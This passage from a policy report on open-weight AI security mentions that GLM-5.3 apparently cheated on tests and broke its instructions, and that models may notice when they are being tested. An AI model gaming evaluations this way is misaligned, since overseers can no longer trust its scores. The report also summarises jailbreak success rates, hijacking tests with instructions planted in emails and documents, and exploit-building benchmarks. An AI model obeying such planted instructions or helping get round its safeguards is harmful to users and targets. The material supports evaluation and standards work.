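Some forms of partial release are still experimental. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server, so that nobody could run the model without access to that server, but an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form, though current techniques can handle only models with tens of millions of weights.

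A trial period is much simpler. In April 2025, people outside OpenAI noticed that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. A developer that offers a model as a hosted service for a few weeks before publishing the weights can find and fix that kind of fault in time.

UK AISI's researchers rate filtering and audits with full access to the model as two of the most important methods. Filtering lowers the risk, and audits show how much remains.

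### What a standard could require now

The most natural standard would require an outcome, such as safeguards that survive a stated amount of tampering. Engineers test locks and safes this way, and buyers can understand the result. For AI models, however, experts have not agreed on whether to measure tampering in tokens, training steps, computing or effort, and results vary greatly with the attack and its settings. A developer could also train its model to resist only the official test. The threshold is also hard to set, because one that today's models can meet would stop hardly anyone with a few thousand dollars, and a serious one would probably rule out every capable open-weight model. Ruling out open release might be right for some models, but lawmakers should decide that openly and not leave it to a technical committee's choice of number.

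A standard could instead require a process. The developer would have to:

- state what it filtered from the training data, how much it removed and how it checked the result;
- fine-tune the model for harm, with a stated budget, and compare the result with existing open and closed models;
- write down before testing which results would stop publication;
- record who made the decision and on what evidence.

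Developers can do all of this today, and OpenAI has done much of it. UK AISI has published a checklist that could serve as a starting point. But a developer can follow every step and still publish a dangerous model, or run tests too weak to reveal anything alarming. An outside auditor with full access would make such weak testing harder. The third item matters most because it keeps a developer from deciding what counts as dangerous after seeing the scores.

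Under tiered release, the result of such a process determines how widely a developer shares a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe. Most models would stay freely available. If a model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as researchers now apply for access to the medical records in UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a controlled environment without getting the weights. Developers would not release any model that was too dangerous for all of these tiers.

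This is the only one of the three approaches that allows for the possibility that no safeguard will be good enough. However, it depends on thresholds specific to open-weight models, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody has yet set out. They argue that the warning levels should be lower than for closed models, whose remaining safeguards reduce some of the risk. In the middle tier, one careless or dishonest researcher could also leak the files to everyone.

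Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, is one of the two organisations behind the framework. Its report on GLM-4.5 was among those in which Casper and colleagues found no mention of any of the five methods. The framework does not bind Z.ai, but outsiders can use it to hold the company to account.

### Immature science and small developers

Critics can fairly object that it is too early for such requirements. The best-performing method changed in the fifteen months between *Deep Ignorance* and *DETER*. A threshold written into a formal standard in 2025 would already look arbitrary, and developers might have kept using an outdated method because the standard named it. Worst-case testing on OpenAI's scale also takes money and specialist staff that a university group or a start-up doesn't have. If every developer had to do it, only large companies could afford to publish weights, and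 much of the benefit of openness would be lost.

The first half of the objection is a strong argument against requiring a fixed outcome but a weak one against requiring a process. A rule requiring developers to test with the best known attacks and publish the results would not have to change as the science advances, because it does not specify a method. It would also produce evidence the field lacks, since most developers currently publish nothing that others could compare.

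The burden on small developers depends on whom the standard covers. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to general-purpose models whose abilities in dangerous areas approach or match the best available, so that other developers are spared. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models in 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Requiring the same tests for all of them would make little sense. Very few organisations can train a model near the frontier, and those few can afford to test it. Smaller developers can afford filtering too, since it costs less than 1% as much as training.

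But a rule limited to large general-purpose models would miss some small models that could be dangerous. The biggest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained had 3 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of a leading language model. Developers usually publish the weights of such biological models, and the researchers warn that misuse could help someone design dangerous new pathogens. A standard would therefore have to define its scope by what a model can do in a dangerous field, so even a small laboratory working on viruses would have to run some tests.

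## How governments test open-weight models

Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, including a government that doubts the developer's own results. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models. Britain and Japan have tested some of the same ones, so the three countries' findings can be compared.

### From download to score

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, describes the method in detail. The testers worked as follows:

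1. They downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on their own cloud servers. They chose a compressed version with one byte per weight, because Z.ai itself seems to serve that version to its customers.
2. They used the developer's recommended settings and repeated two of its published tests, one in science and one in mathematics. Matching results suggested that they had set the model up correctly and that compression had done little harm.
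3. They measured capability with nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics.
4. They measured resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The model worked in a simulated office where the testers had planted such instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents.
5. They tested the safeguards with 30 openly malicious hacking requests and a set of sensitive biology questions, with and without jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).
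6. They compared the results with those of American and Chinese reference models.

CAISI tried 31 published hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. An automated system then searched for stronger attacks, which GLM-5.2 resisted better than other open-weight models but worse than closed American ones. It refused most of CAISI's malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. However, when tested as an agent, it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. These tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, so a criminal could get the same help by leaving theirs out.

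Testing this way takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. In early 2026 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, looked for contractors that could run newly published models at short notice without keeping the test data, according to Hansen, a reporter at the technology news site MeriTalk.

In return, open weights give testers several advantages over a closed service. The developer never sees the questions, which matters when they concern biological weapons or when the testers want to reuse them. The model can't change during a test, and another country can repeat the test on the same files years later. Testers can also fine-tune the model, remove its refusals or examine its internal calculations.

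CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained-in refusals intact, though it acknowledged that people can remove them. Its safeguard results therefore show only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts, which is useful to adopters whose customers might try jailbreaks. To judge whether the model was safe to publish, CAISI would have needed a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

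### Turning scores into months

CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, such that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converts θ to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a task where GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of success, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. CAISI expresses the lag in months by finding the earlier American model with a similar score.

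A single overall score doesn't show how much a model's performance varies between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored at least 96% on all three mathematics benchmarks, close to GPT-5.5, but CAISI estimated its score on a set of difficult hacking challenges at 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. An adopter that wants a model for accounting and an official worried about cyberattacks would draw different conclusions from these results.

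| Models | General ability | Hacking | Hijacking and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | Best American model solved over 20% more tasks | Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Similar to GPT-5, about 8 months older | 32% on the hacking challenges | No results published |
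| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Similar to GPT-5.2, about 6 months older | Similar to Opus 4.6, about 4 months older | No published hijacking attack worked |

The first row comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which covered 19 benchmarks and four American models. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. GLM-5.2's results suggest that Chinese developers can make models much harder to hijack. However, CAISI changed its tests and comparison models between the two reports, so the improvement can't be measured exactly.

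Official tests have also corrected developers' claims. According to DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro performed as well as American models only two months older. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months, partly because it used benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including two that are not public. A developer can report only the benchmarks on which its model does well, and public questions may have been in the model's training data. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results.

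### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

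In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their results should be treated with caution, but CAISI had already found that the previous GLM model did not refuse requests to build exploits.

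Japan's AI Safety Institute published a separate evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). On the same day, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) described tests by the security company Irregular in which the model succeeded at multistage attacks but also broke its instructions. Cheating makes scores hard to interpret. If a model looks up the answer online instead of working it out, its score depends on whether the testers gave it internet access.

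### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published a joint evaluation on 23 July. They ran only a few tests, all on hacking, because of how the model was hosted.

The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It consists of 41 vulnerabilities, all from after 2023, in V8, the software that runs the code on web pages in Google's Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score depends on how many of 16 milestones the model reaches. An easy milestone is crashing V8, and the most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The institutes also used The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated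 attack on a corporate network.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The American ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The zero in the second row matters more than the overall score, because an exploit that only crashes a browser is far less useful to a criminal than one that takes over the computer. On the network, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it initial access.

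Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. The institutes had switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the table suggests.

UK AISI and CAISI called the evaluation preliminary. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports tests on a copy of the model that the company ran itself. Kimi K3 did well on limited technical tasks, including browser exploitation, and was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can solve many limited tasks and still fail at the last stage of a hard exploit.

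### Two scores for the same model

Suppose two institutes download the same model and give it the same 100 hacking tasks:

- 40 are short, and the model solves them 90% of the time.
- 30 are long. The model solves half of them if it can use 2 million tokens, and none with less.
- 30 need a debugger, a tool for examining a running program. The model solves 40% of them with the debugger and none without it.

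The first institute allows 1 million tokens, no debugger and one attempt per task. It should expect a score of 40 × 0.9 = 36%. The second makes three changes:

| Set-up | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 million tokens, no debugger, one attempt | 36% |
| 5 million tokens, no debugger, one attempt | 51% |
| 5 million tokens, a debugger, one attempt | 63% |
| 5 million tokens, a debugger, success in any of three attempts | 90% |

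Both institutes' results are valid. The first measured what the model does under tight limits, and the second measured what a patient attacker with good tools might get out of it. If they published only their scores, a minister could reasonably think they had tested different models.

Similar but smaller differences occur in practice. CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 21.4%, and the joint evaluation two weeks later gave it 24%. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores would have been 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The developer's page *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes running ExploitBench on that model through Anthropic's tool Claude Code and counting every milestone the model reached in any of three rounds of testing. CAISI used a different agent program for GLM-5.2, so comparing its score for that model with Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 would probably overstate the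 improvement.

### Effort and token limits

Critics argue that official tests underestimate models because the testers don't work hard enough to draw out their full capabilities. UK AISI suspects that its own July study slightly underestimated models for this reason. The agentic tests in CAISI's GLM-5.2 evaluation used a fairly simple standard agent, whereas an attacker could spend weeks building tools around one model.

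CAISI can reply that using the same set-up for every model is fair and keeps testers from trying harder with some than with others. This is a good reason to use a common set-up for ranking models, but a weaker one for judging how dangerous a model is, because the public needs to know what skilled users could do with it. A sensible solution is to run two clearly labelled tests, one with the same tools for every model and one with the best tools available for each.

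Token limits raise a related problem. In several tests, CAISI allowed up to 1 million "weighted tokens" per task. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads adds 23% of a token, and all the text it reads, including repeats, adds another 2%. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens, read 1 million new ones and processed 20 million in total would use

300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000

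and would have almost nothing left. Some limit is necessary, since tests cost money and a model could otherwise run indefinitely. But equal token limits favour expensive models. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro was far cheaper per task than a similar closed model, so an attacker with a fixed budget could give DeepSeek far more attempts. Institutes could deal with this by reporting scores at several budgets, in dollars as well as tokens.

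### The choice of comparison models

A model can look good or bad depending on what testers compare it with. In 2025 NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token. CAISI's published rule is reasonable, but a conclusion about value for money shouldn't depend on a single comparison.

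In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without extra filters, as an adopter would receive it, and ran the closed American models with the filters their customers get. This compares the products fairly, but it doesn't show that American developers are better at training models to refuse, because part of the difference comes from filters that an open-weight developer can't impose. A comparison with American open-weight models would be more useful to an adopter that has already decided to run its own model.

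### Results that come after release

Most of these tests came too late to influence the models' publication. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's report is dated 8 July. The assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared almost three weeks after the weights. The results could still help defenders decide how urgently to patch their systems and help adopters choose a model.

The trial periods for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 gave governments a better opportunity to test the models. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing Kimi K3's weights. During a trial period, however, outside testers depend on the developer for access, and they lack most of the advantages of having the weights unless the developer gives them a private copy. An American review scheme would not by itself oblige a company in Beijing to provide that copy or to wait for the results before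 releasing the weights.

### The charge of industrial policy

CAISI's reports on Chinese models serve an openly political purpose as well as a technical one. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The Trump administration's AI plan directs CAISI to study Chinese frontier models, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI also tested how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones.

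In NIST's index of CAISI's work, the open-weight models with their own reports come from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, while American models mostly appear as comparisons. Chinese models therefore have many more chances to make the news for security faults, and anyone considering an American or European open-weight model has less official evidence to consult.

The measurements look more reliable than the politics might suggest. CAISI has published results that favour Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. It explains its methods in some detail, and anyone with enough hardware can download the same weights and repeat the tests that use public benchmarks. GLM-5.2 also scored level with Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's separate set of short hacking tasks. Readers can reasonably trust the scores while being more sceptical about which models CAISI chose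 to test and how ministers described the results.

### Shared methods

The main attempt to make such tests comparable comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the members agreed in early 2026. They agreed, among other things, that evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, and report uncertainty. Evaluators should also test in different languages and cultural settings, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

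In July the Network turned these principles into practical advice with NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators score them. Evaluators should always use the same scoring rules for every model, but they may adapt prompts and settings if they want to know the most that each model can do. Several other practices deal directly with the problems above:

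- **Separate practice and test questions.** Evaluators should adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results from another. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70–80% for adjustment and 20–30% for the final test.
- **A record of the set-up.** This includes the model version, the company or server that ran it, any known compression, the state of the safeguards, the number of attempts and the reasoning effort (how much the model works on a problem before it answers).
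- **Full logs.** Someone should read them to look for cheating, misunderstood instructions and signs that the model knew it was being tested.
- **A check against published results.** A large difference may mean that the evaluator is running a damaged or badly configured copy.

For open-weight models, institutes could also publish the hashes of the files they tested. Another country could then confirm that it had the same files, which isn't possible with a closed service.

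The guidance leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people. These include nearly all the tests that matter most for deciding whether a model is safe to publish, such as the network attack that Kimi K3 completed. Many of its practices would also work for agents, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the Network's next guidance.

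Members also have to decide how much to share. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, summarised in the same post, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about aims and methods but withhold dangerous test questions and jailbreak details. Keeping questions secret also keeps them out of future models' training data. But if CAISI keeps a benchmark private, Japan can't repeat the test. Trusted institutes could exchange such questions confidentially, or each could test the same model with its own private set and compare the rankings.

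The members don't all have the same reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI will use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as good measurement. Shared methods make it easier to notice if those interests affect a result, but they don't oblige any country to accept another's tests, and the guidance is voluntary.

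### How much a model helps a person

Benchmarks measure a model's ability, but some risks depend on what a person can do with the model's help. The difference the model makes is called uplift. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI (formerly CAISI) released NIST's draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027.

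In a simple uplift study, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the model, and the other has only an ordinary alternative such as a search engine. Then

uplift = share who succeed with the model − share who succeed without it

Suppose 17 of 50 people succeed at a task with the model and 10 of another 50 succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 14 percentage points, but its 95% margin of error is about 17 points, so the model might have made no difference. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 590 people in each group. Studies of that size are expensive, especially if the task requires a laboratory, and most models would be out of date before the study ended.

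The results of a study on an open-weight model also depend on what each group can use. If the comparison group has only a search engine, the study measures the model's total effect. If that group can use the best open-weight model already available, the study comes closer to measuring the marginal risk of publishing another one. The group testing the new model should use a copy without refusals, because a determined criminal would do the same.

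Uplift studies are most useful in fields such as biology, where a person still has to do the practical work. They are less useful for hacking when an agent can carry out the whole attack, because the person may do little more than choose the target.

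## Who writes the standards and how they are brought into line

A few national cyber agencies wrote most of the common advice on AI security, and standards bodies have since turned some of it into formal requirements. Both groups mostly had in mind suppliers that run AI as a service or sell it under contract. Their documents cover much of what an adopter of an open-weight model has to check, but very little of what a developer has to decide before publishing one.

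### Joint guidance from cyber agencies

Joint publication is the quickest way to issue the same advice in several countries. One agency writes a draft, its partners comment on it, and they publish the final text under all their names. No parliament or standards committee has to vote on it, and the advice is not binding.

In November 2023, the British agency NCSC and its American counterpart CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 16 other countries also signed. They advised developers to record where their training data came from, provide hashes or signatures, and release a model only after testing its security. In April 2024, agencies from five countries added advice on deploying AI systems built by others. This advice suits adopters of open-weight models well, because the agencies told them to check the origin and integrity of every file and to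 inspect a downloaded model in an isolated environment first. In May 2025, American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies warned about the poisoning of training data and recommended signing each revision of a dataset.

The guidance on AI agents followed on 1 May 2026, and CISA's notice (2026) lists six agencies from five countries. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), by the Australian agency and its partners, recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Organisations should also verify that outside components come from trusted sources, keep a register of them and run only approved versions. The agencies warn about "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name close to a legitimate one, much as Mithril Security did with its altered model.

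ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend being able to return an agent to a version known to behave well. This is easier with an open-weight model than a closed one because the adopter can keep the old files. But the agencies' advice on components covers tools, software packages and other agents, so adopters have to work out for themselves that a downloaded model is also a component. The agencies acknowledge "the immaturity of relevant standards" for agents.

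The later documents in this series have far fewer signatories than the first. No agency from an EU country signed any of the last three, and no Chinese agency has signed any of them.

### A British code becomes a European Standard

A government can also write a code for its own country and then offer it to a standards body. In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI and took it to ETSI, a European standards body with members around the world. ETSI (2025) issued a technical specification that April containing 13 principles divided into 72 provisions. National standards bodies examined and voted on a revised text between September and December. ETSI then published it as EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

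In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the British trade association techUK traces the standard to both the British code and the 2023 guidelines. ETSI's list of what a developer should document, from the sources of training data to likely failures, is almost the same as the list in the guidelines. The guidelines included hashes as one item of good documentation, whereas ETSI made publishing them a separate requirement.

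European national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's standard and withdraw any standard that conflicted with it. The Estonian edition took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its edition a week later. Adoption puts the standard in a national catalogue but doesn't oblige companies to follow it. An organisation that claims to follow it must meet every provision worded with "shall", while provisions worded with "should" are recommendations. ETSI has also written a companion specification on how to assess whether a system conforms.

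According to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes new standard setting baseline cybersecurity requirements*, ETSI describes its standard as the first globally applicable one of its kind. Anyone can download and use it for free, but no standards body outside Europe has to adopt it.

Britain has used this route before. Its 2018 code for internet-connected household devices became an ETSI specification in 2019 and a European Standard in 2020. Parliament later made some of its requirements compulsory, including a duty to tell buyers how long a device will receive security updates. Singapore signed agreements with Finland and Germany to recognise each other's security labels for such devices. The AI standard could follow the same path. However, a household camera has one manufacturer that can send it updates, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot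 push updates to copies that others have downloaded.

### ISO, IEC and NIST

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in which each national delegation has one vote. China and the United States both belong to it. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper, the committee takes up only what its members propose, works slowly, normally revises a standard every five years, and puts most of its texts behind a paywall. Five years is a long time in a field where the best-performing method for keeping dangerous abilities out of a model changed in fifteen months.

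The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. Auditors can certify an organisation against it, but an adopter can learn little from the certificate about a particular set of weights. A sister committee has been working on ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems and was still a draft in 2025.

The American standards agency NIST is preparing two sets of guidance. It released a preliminary draft of the first, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. The draft applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, resisting attacks that use AI, and using AI for defence. NIST took comments until 30 January and held three online working sessions in the spring. It has renamed the project page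 *Cyber SI Profile* to match the US government's new term for AI, and still lists the status there as "Reviewing Comments".

The second set consists of overlays, which select security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and adapt them to a particular kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* page lists five planned overlays, for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

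This work is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025, but it released only an annotated outline in January (NIST, 2026). In May, NIST manager Victoria Pillitteri expected the profile and the first overlay that summer, the overlay for agents by early autumn and final versions by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*. The January outline is still the latest document listed on the overlay project's page, which NIST has edited since the change of terminology. The first overlay is for predictive AI, such as credit scoring, so it will do little to help an adopter of an open-weight language model.

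| Document | Issuer and countries | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI guidelines | Cyber agencies of 18 countries | Published November 2023 | Guidance |
| AI data security guidance | Agencies of Australia, New Zealand, the UK and the US | Published May 2025 | Guidance |
| AI agents guidance | The same four countries and Canada | Published May 2026 | Guidance |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI, with adoption across Europe | Published December 2025 | Formal standard, voluntary |
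| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, worldwide | Published 2023 | Formal standard, voluntary, open to certification |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST, US | Preliminary draft | Guidance |
| Overlays for AI systems | NIST, US | Outline of the first one | Guidance |

### Requirements that assume a provider in control

The joint guidance and the ETSI standard are the most relevant of these texts to open-weight models. Together they cover four topics, but very unevenly.

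| Document | Publishing weights | Altered copies | Provenance | End of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI guidelines | Security tests before release | Hashes or signatures | Sources of training data | Advice on updates only |
| AI data security guidance | Not covered | Signatures on datasets | Origin of data | Secure deletion of data |
| AI agents guidance | Not covered | Trusted sources and approved versions | Software bills of materials | Up-to-date components and a way back to older versions |
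| EN 304 223 | Security tests before release | Hashes, and new tests by the adopter | Sources of training data, with web address and date | Patches "where possible", and deletion of an organisation's own data |

None of the four documents calls for developers to assess what a malicious stranger could do with the weights. This is partly because cyber agencies are responsible for protecting organisations that use technology, so they ask whether an attacker could harm the AI system and its owner. NIST has a separate draft on the misuse of powerful models, and its planned overlay for developers is meant to connect that draft to ordinary security controls. The overlay could therefore be the first of these documents to cover both attacks on a model and its misuse, but NIST has not yet published a draft of it.

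ETSI acknowledges that some of its provisions for developers are "less applicable to AI systems involving open-source models", but refers readers to a separate guide instead of listing them in the standard. One provision on checking training data cites the infrastructure clause for the rules on open source, but that clause does not mention open source. The provision was probably meant to cite the next clause, on supply chains. Nobody caught the mistake during a three-month vote, which suggests that open models were not a main focus.

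The provisions that depend on a provider in control are easy enough to find:

- **Updates.** Developers have to issue patches where possible and notify the organisations that run their systems. A developer that publishes weights doesn't know who those organisations are.
- **Unresolved threats.** Developers have to tell the same organisations about threats they can't fix, which is impossible for the same reason.
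- **Access limits.** Developers that offer a programming interface have to protect it, for instance by limiting how fast customers can send requests. People who run the weights themselves don't use the interface.
- **Incidents.** Developers and operators should support users during an attack, under terms agreed in contracts. Someone who downloads a model usually has only a licence.
- **End of life.** An organisation that retires a model has to delete the relevant data and settings securely. Other people's copies keep working, and the developer doesn't have to tell anyone that it has stopped maintaining the model.

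The division of responsibilities also becomes confusing. ETSI counts anyone who creates or adapts a model as a developer, including individuals. For the hospital that wants a compressed model to summarise medical letters, the developers include the original developer, the company that fine-tuned the model and the volunteer who compressed it, as well as the hospital if it compresses the model itself. Each must test the model's security before releasing it to others and publish hashes of what it shares. A large company might do this, but an anonymous volunteer probably won't. The model hub is in contact with all of them and could display hashes and warnings, but it has no role of its own in the standard.

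The provisions for adopters work much better. ETSI requires them to repeat evaluations on released models they intend to use. If a model is poorly documented or secured, they must justify their choice in writing, assess the risk, add protective measures and share the documentation with users. The hospital could do all of this without the developer's help.

A valid signature on an old model does not show whether the model needs replacing. A standard could easily fill this gap by requiring developers to publish a signed list of the hashes of versions they no longer support or have found to be faulty. An adopter's software could check the list each time it loads a model, much as web browsers check for withdrawn security certificates. The check would miss altered copies, whose hashes differ, and would not help users who ignore the list.

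### Two industry attempts

Companies could fill some of these gaps faster than governments, and two groups have tried. One is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026, three days after the industry letter on open weights. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 founding members, including Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Red Hat, Siemens, SAP and the South Korean company NAVER. The members want to develop shared tools for finding and fixing weaknesses in AI software.

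Nvidia contributed the first tool, NOOA, a framework that makes agents easier to test, trace and audit. The Linux Foundation defends this focus by arguing that the software around a model largely determines how an agent behaves. The argument is fair for adopters, because controls on an agent's commands work even if the model has an unknown backdoor. NOOA does not address the removal of a model's safeguards, because a criminal has no reason to use it.

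For now, the Alliance is more a software project and a lobbying position than a standards body. Its members have good reasons to make the tools work, as many sell products built on open models. Several also already publish or sign models, and the Linux Foundation hosts the security group behind the OMS signing format. The members could make signatures and bills of materials normal practice by requiring them from one another, but the launch announcement contains no such commitment and no rule about testing before publication. The member list does not include Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or any of the leading Chinese developers.

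The earlier attempt, a standard for the security of the large language model supply chain, did include Chinese companies. The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA) presented it in Shanghai in September 2024. According to Hale, in *First international standard for LLMs to be developed by US-China tech coalition*, Ant, Baidu and Tencent worked on it with Google, Meta and Microsoft. They wanted to prevent data leaks, model tampering and rule-breaking by suppliers at every stage of a model's life.

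The subject was well chosen because American and Chinese adopters both lose if someone tampers with a model, and neither side has to reveal what its best models can do. However, the WDTA standard is a consortium's specification and is binding only where a contract requires it. Employees of six large companies helped to write or review the text, but that doesn't show that any of those companies follows it. Hale does not name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, whose models matter most today, among the participants.

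### What ministers have agreed

Ministers discussed AI security at three meetings in 2026. None of the meetings produced a binding obligation, so the verbs the ministers chose are the best guide to how much they were willing to commit to.

In Paris on 29 May, the G7 (2026) digital ministers said they "commend" the revised reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in 2023 and which led to a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Under the framework, companies voluntarily answer the same questions about how they assess and reduce risks. The ministers also promised to "initiate discussions" on "improving mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". They drew on the work of the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which had met in Paris two days earlier. Brazil, India and Kenya were among the invited countries, according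 to the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026).

Comparability is a sensible aim because most developers of open-weight models publish nothing about how they prepared for tampering, and the rest use different tests. The Hiroshima questions could naturally include whether a company tested a model by fine-tuning it for harm before releasing it, but a company that prefers not to answer can decline to take part. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will have a large say in whether the discussions produce results.

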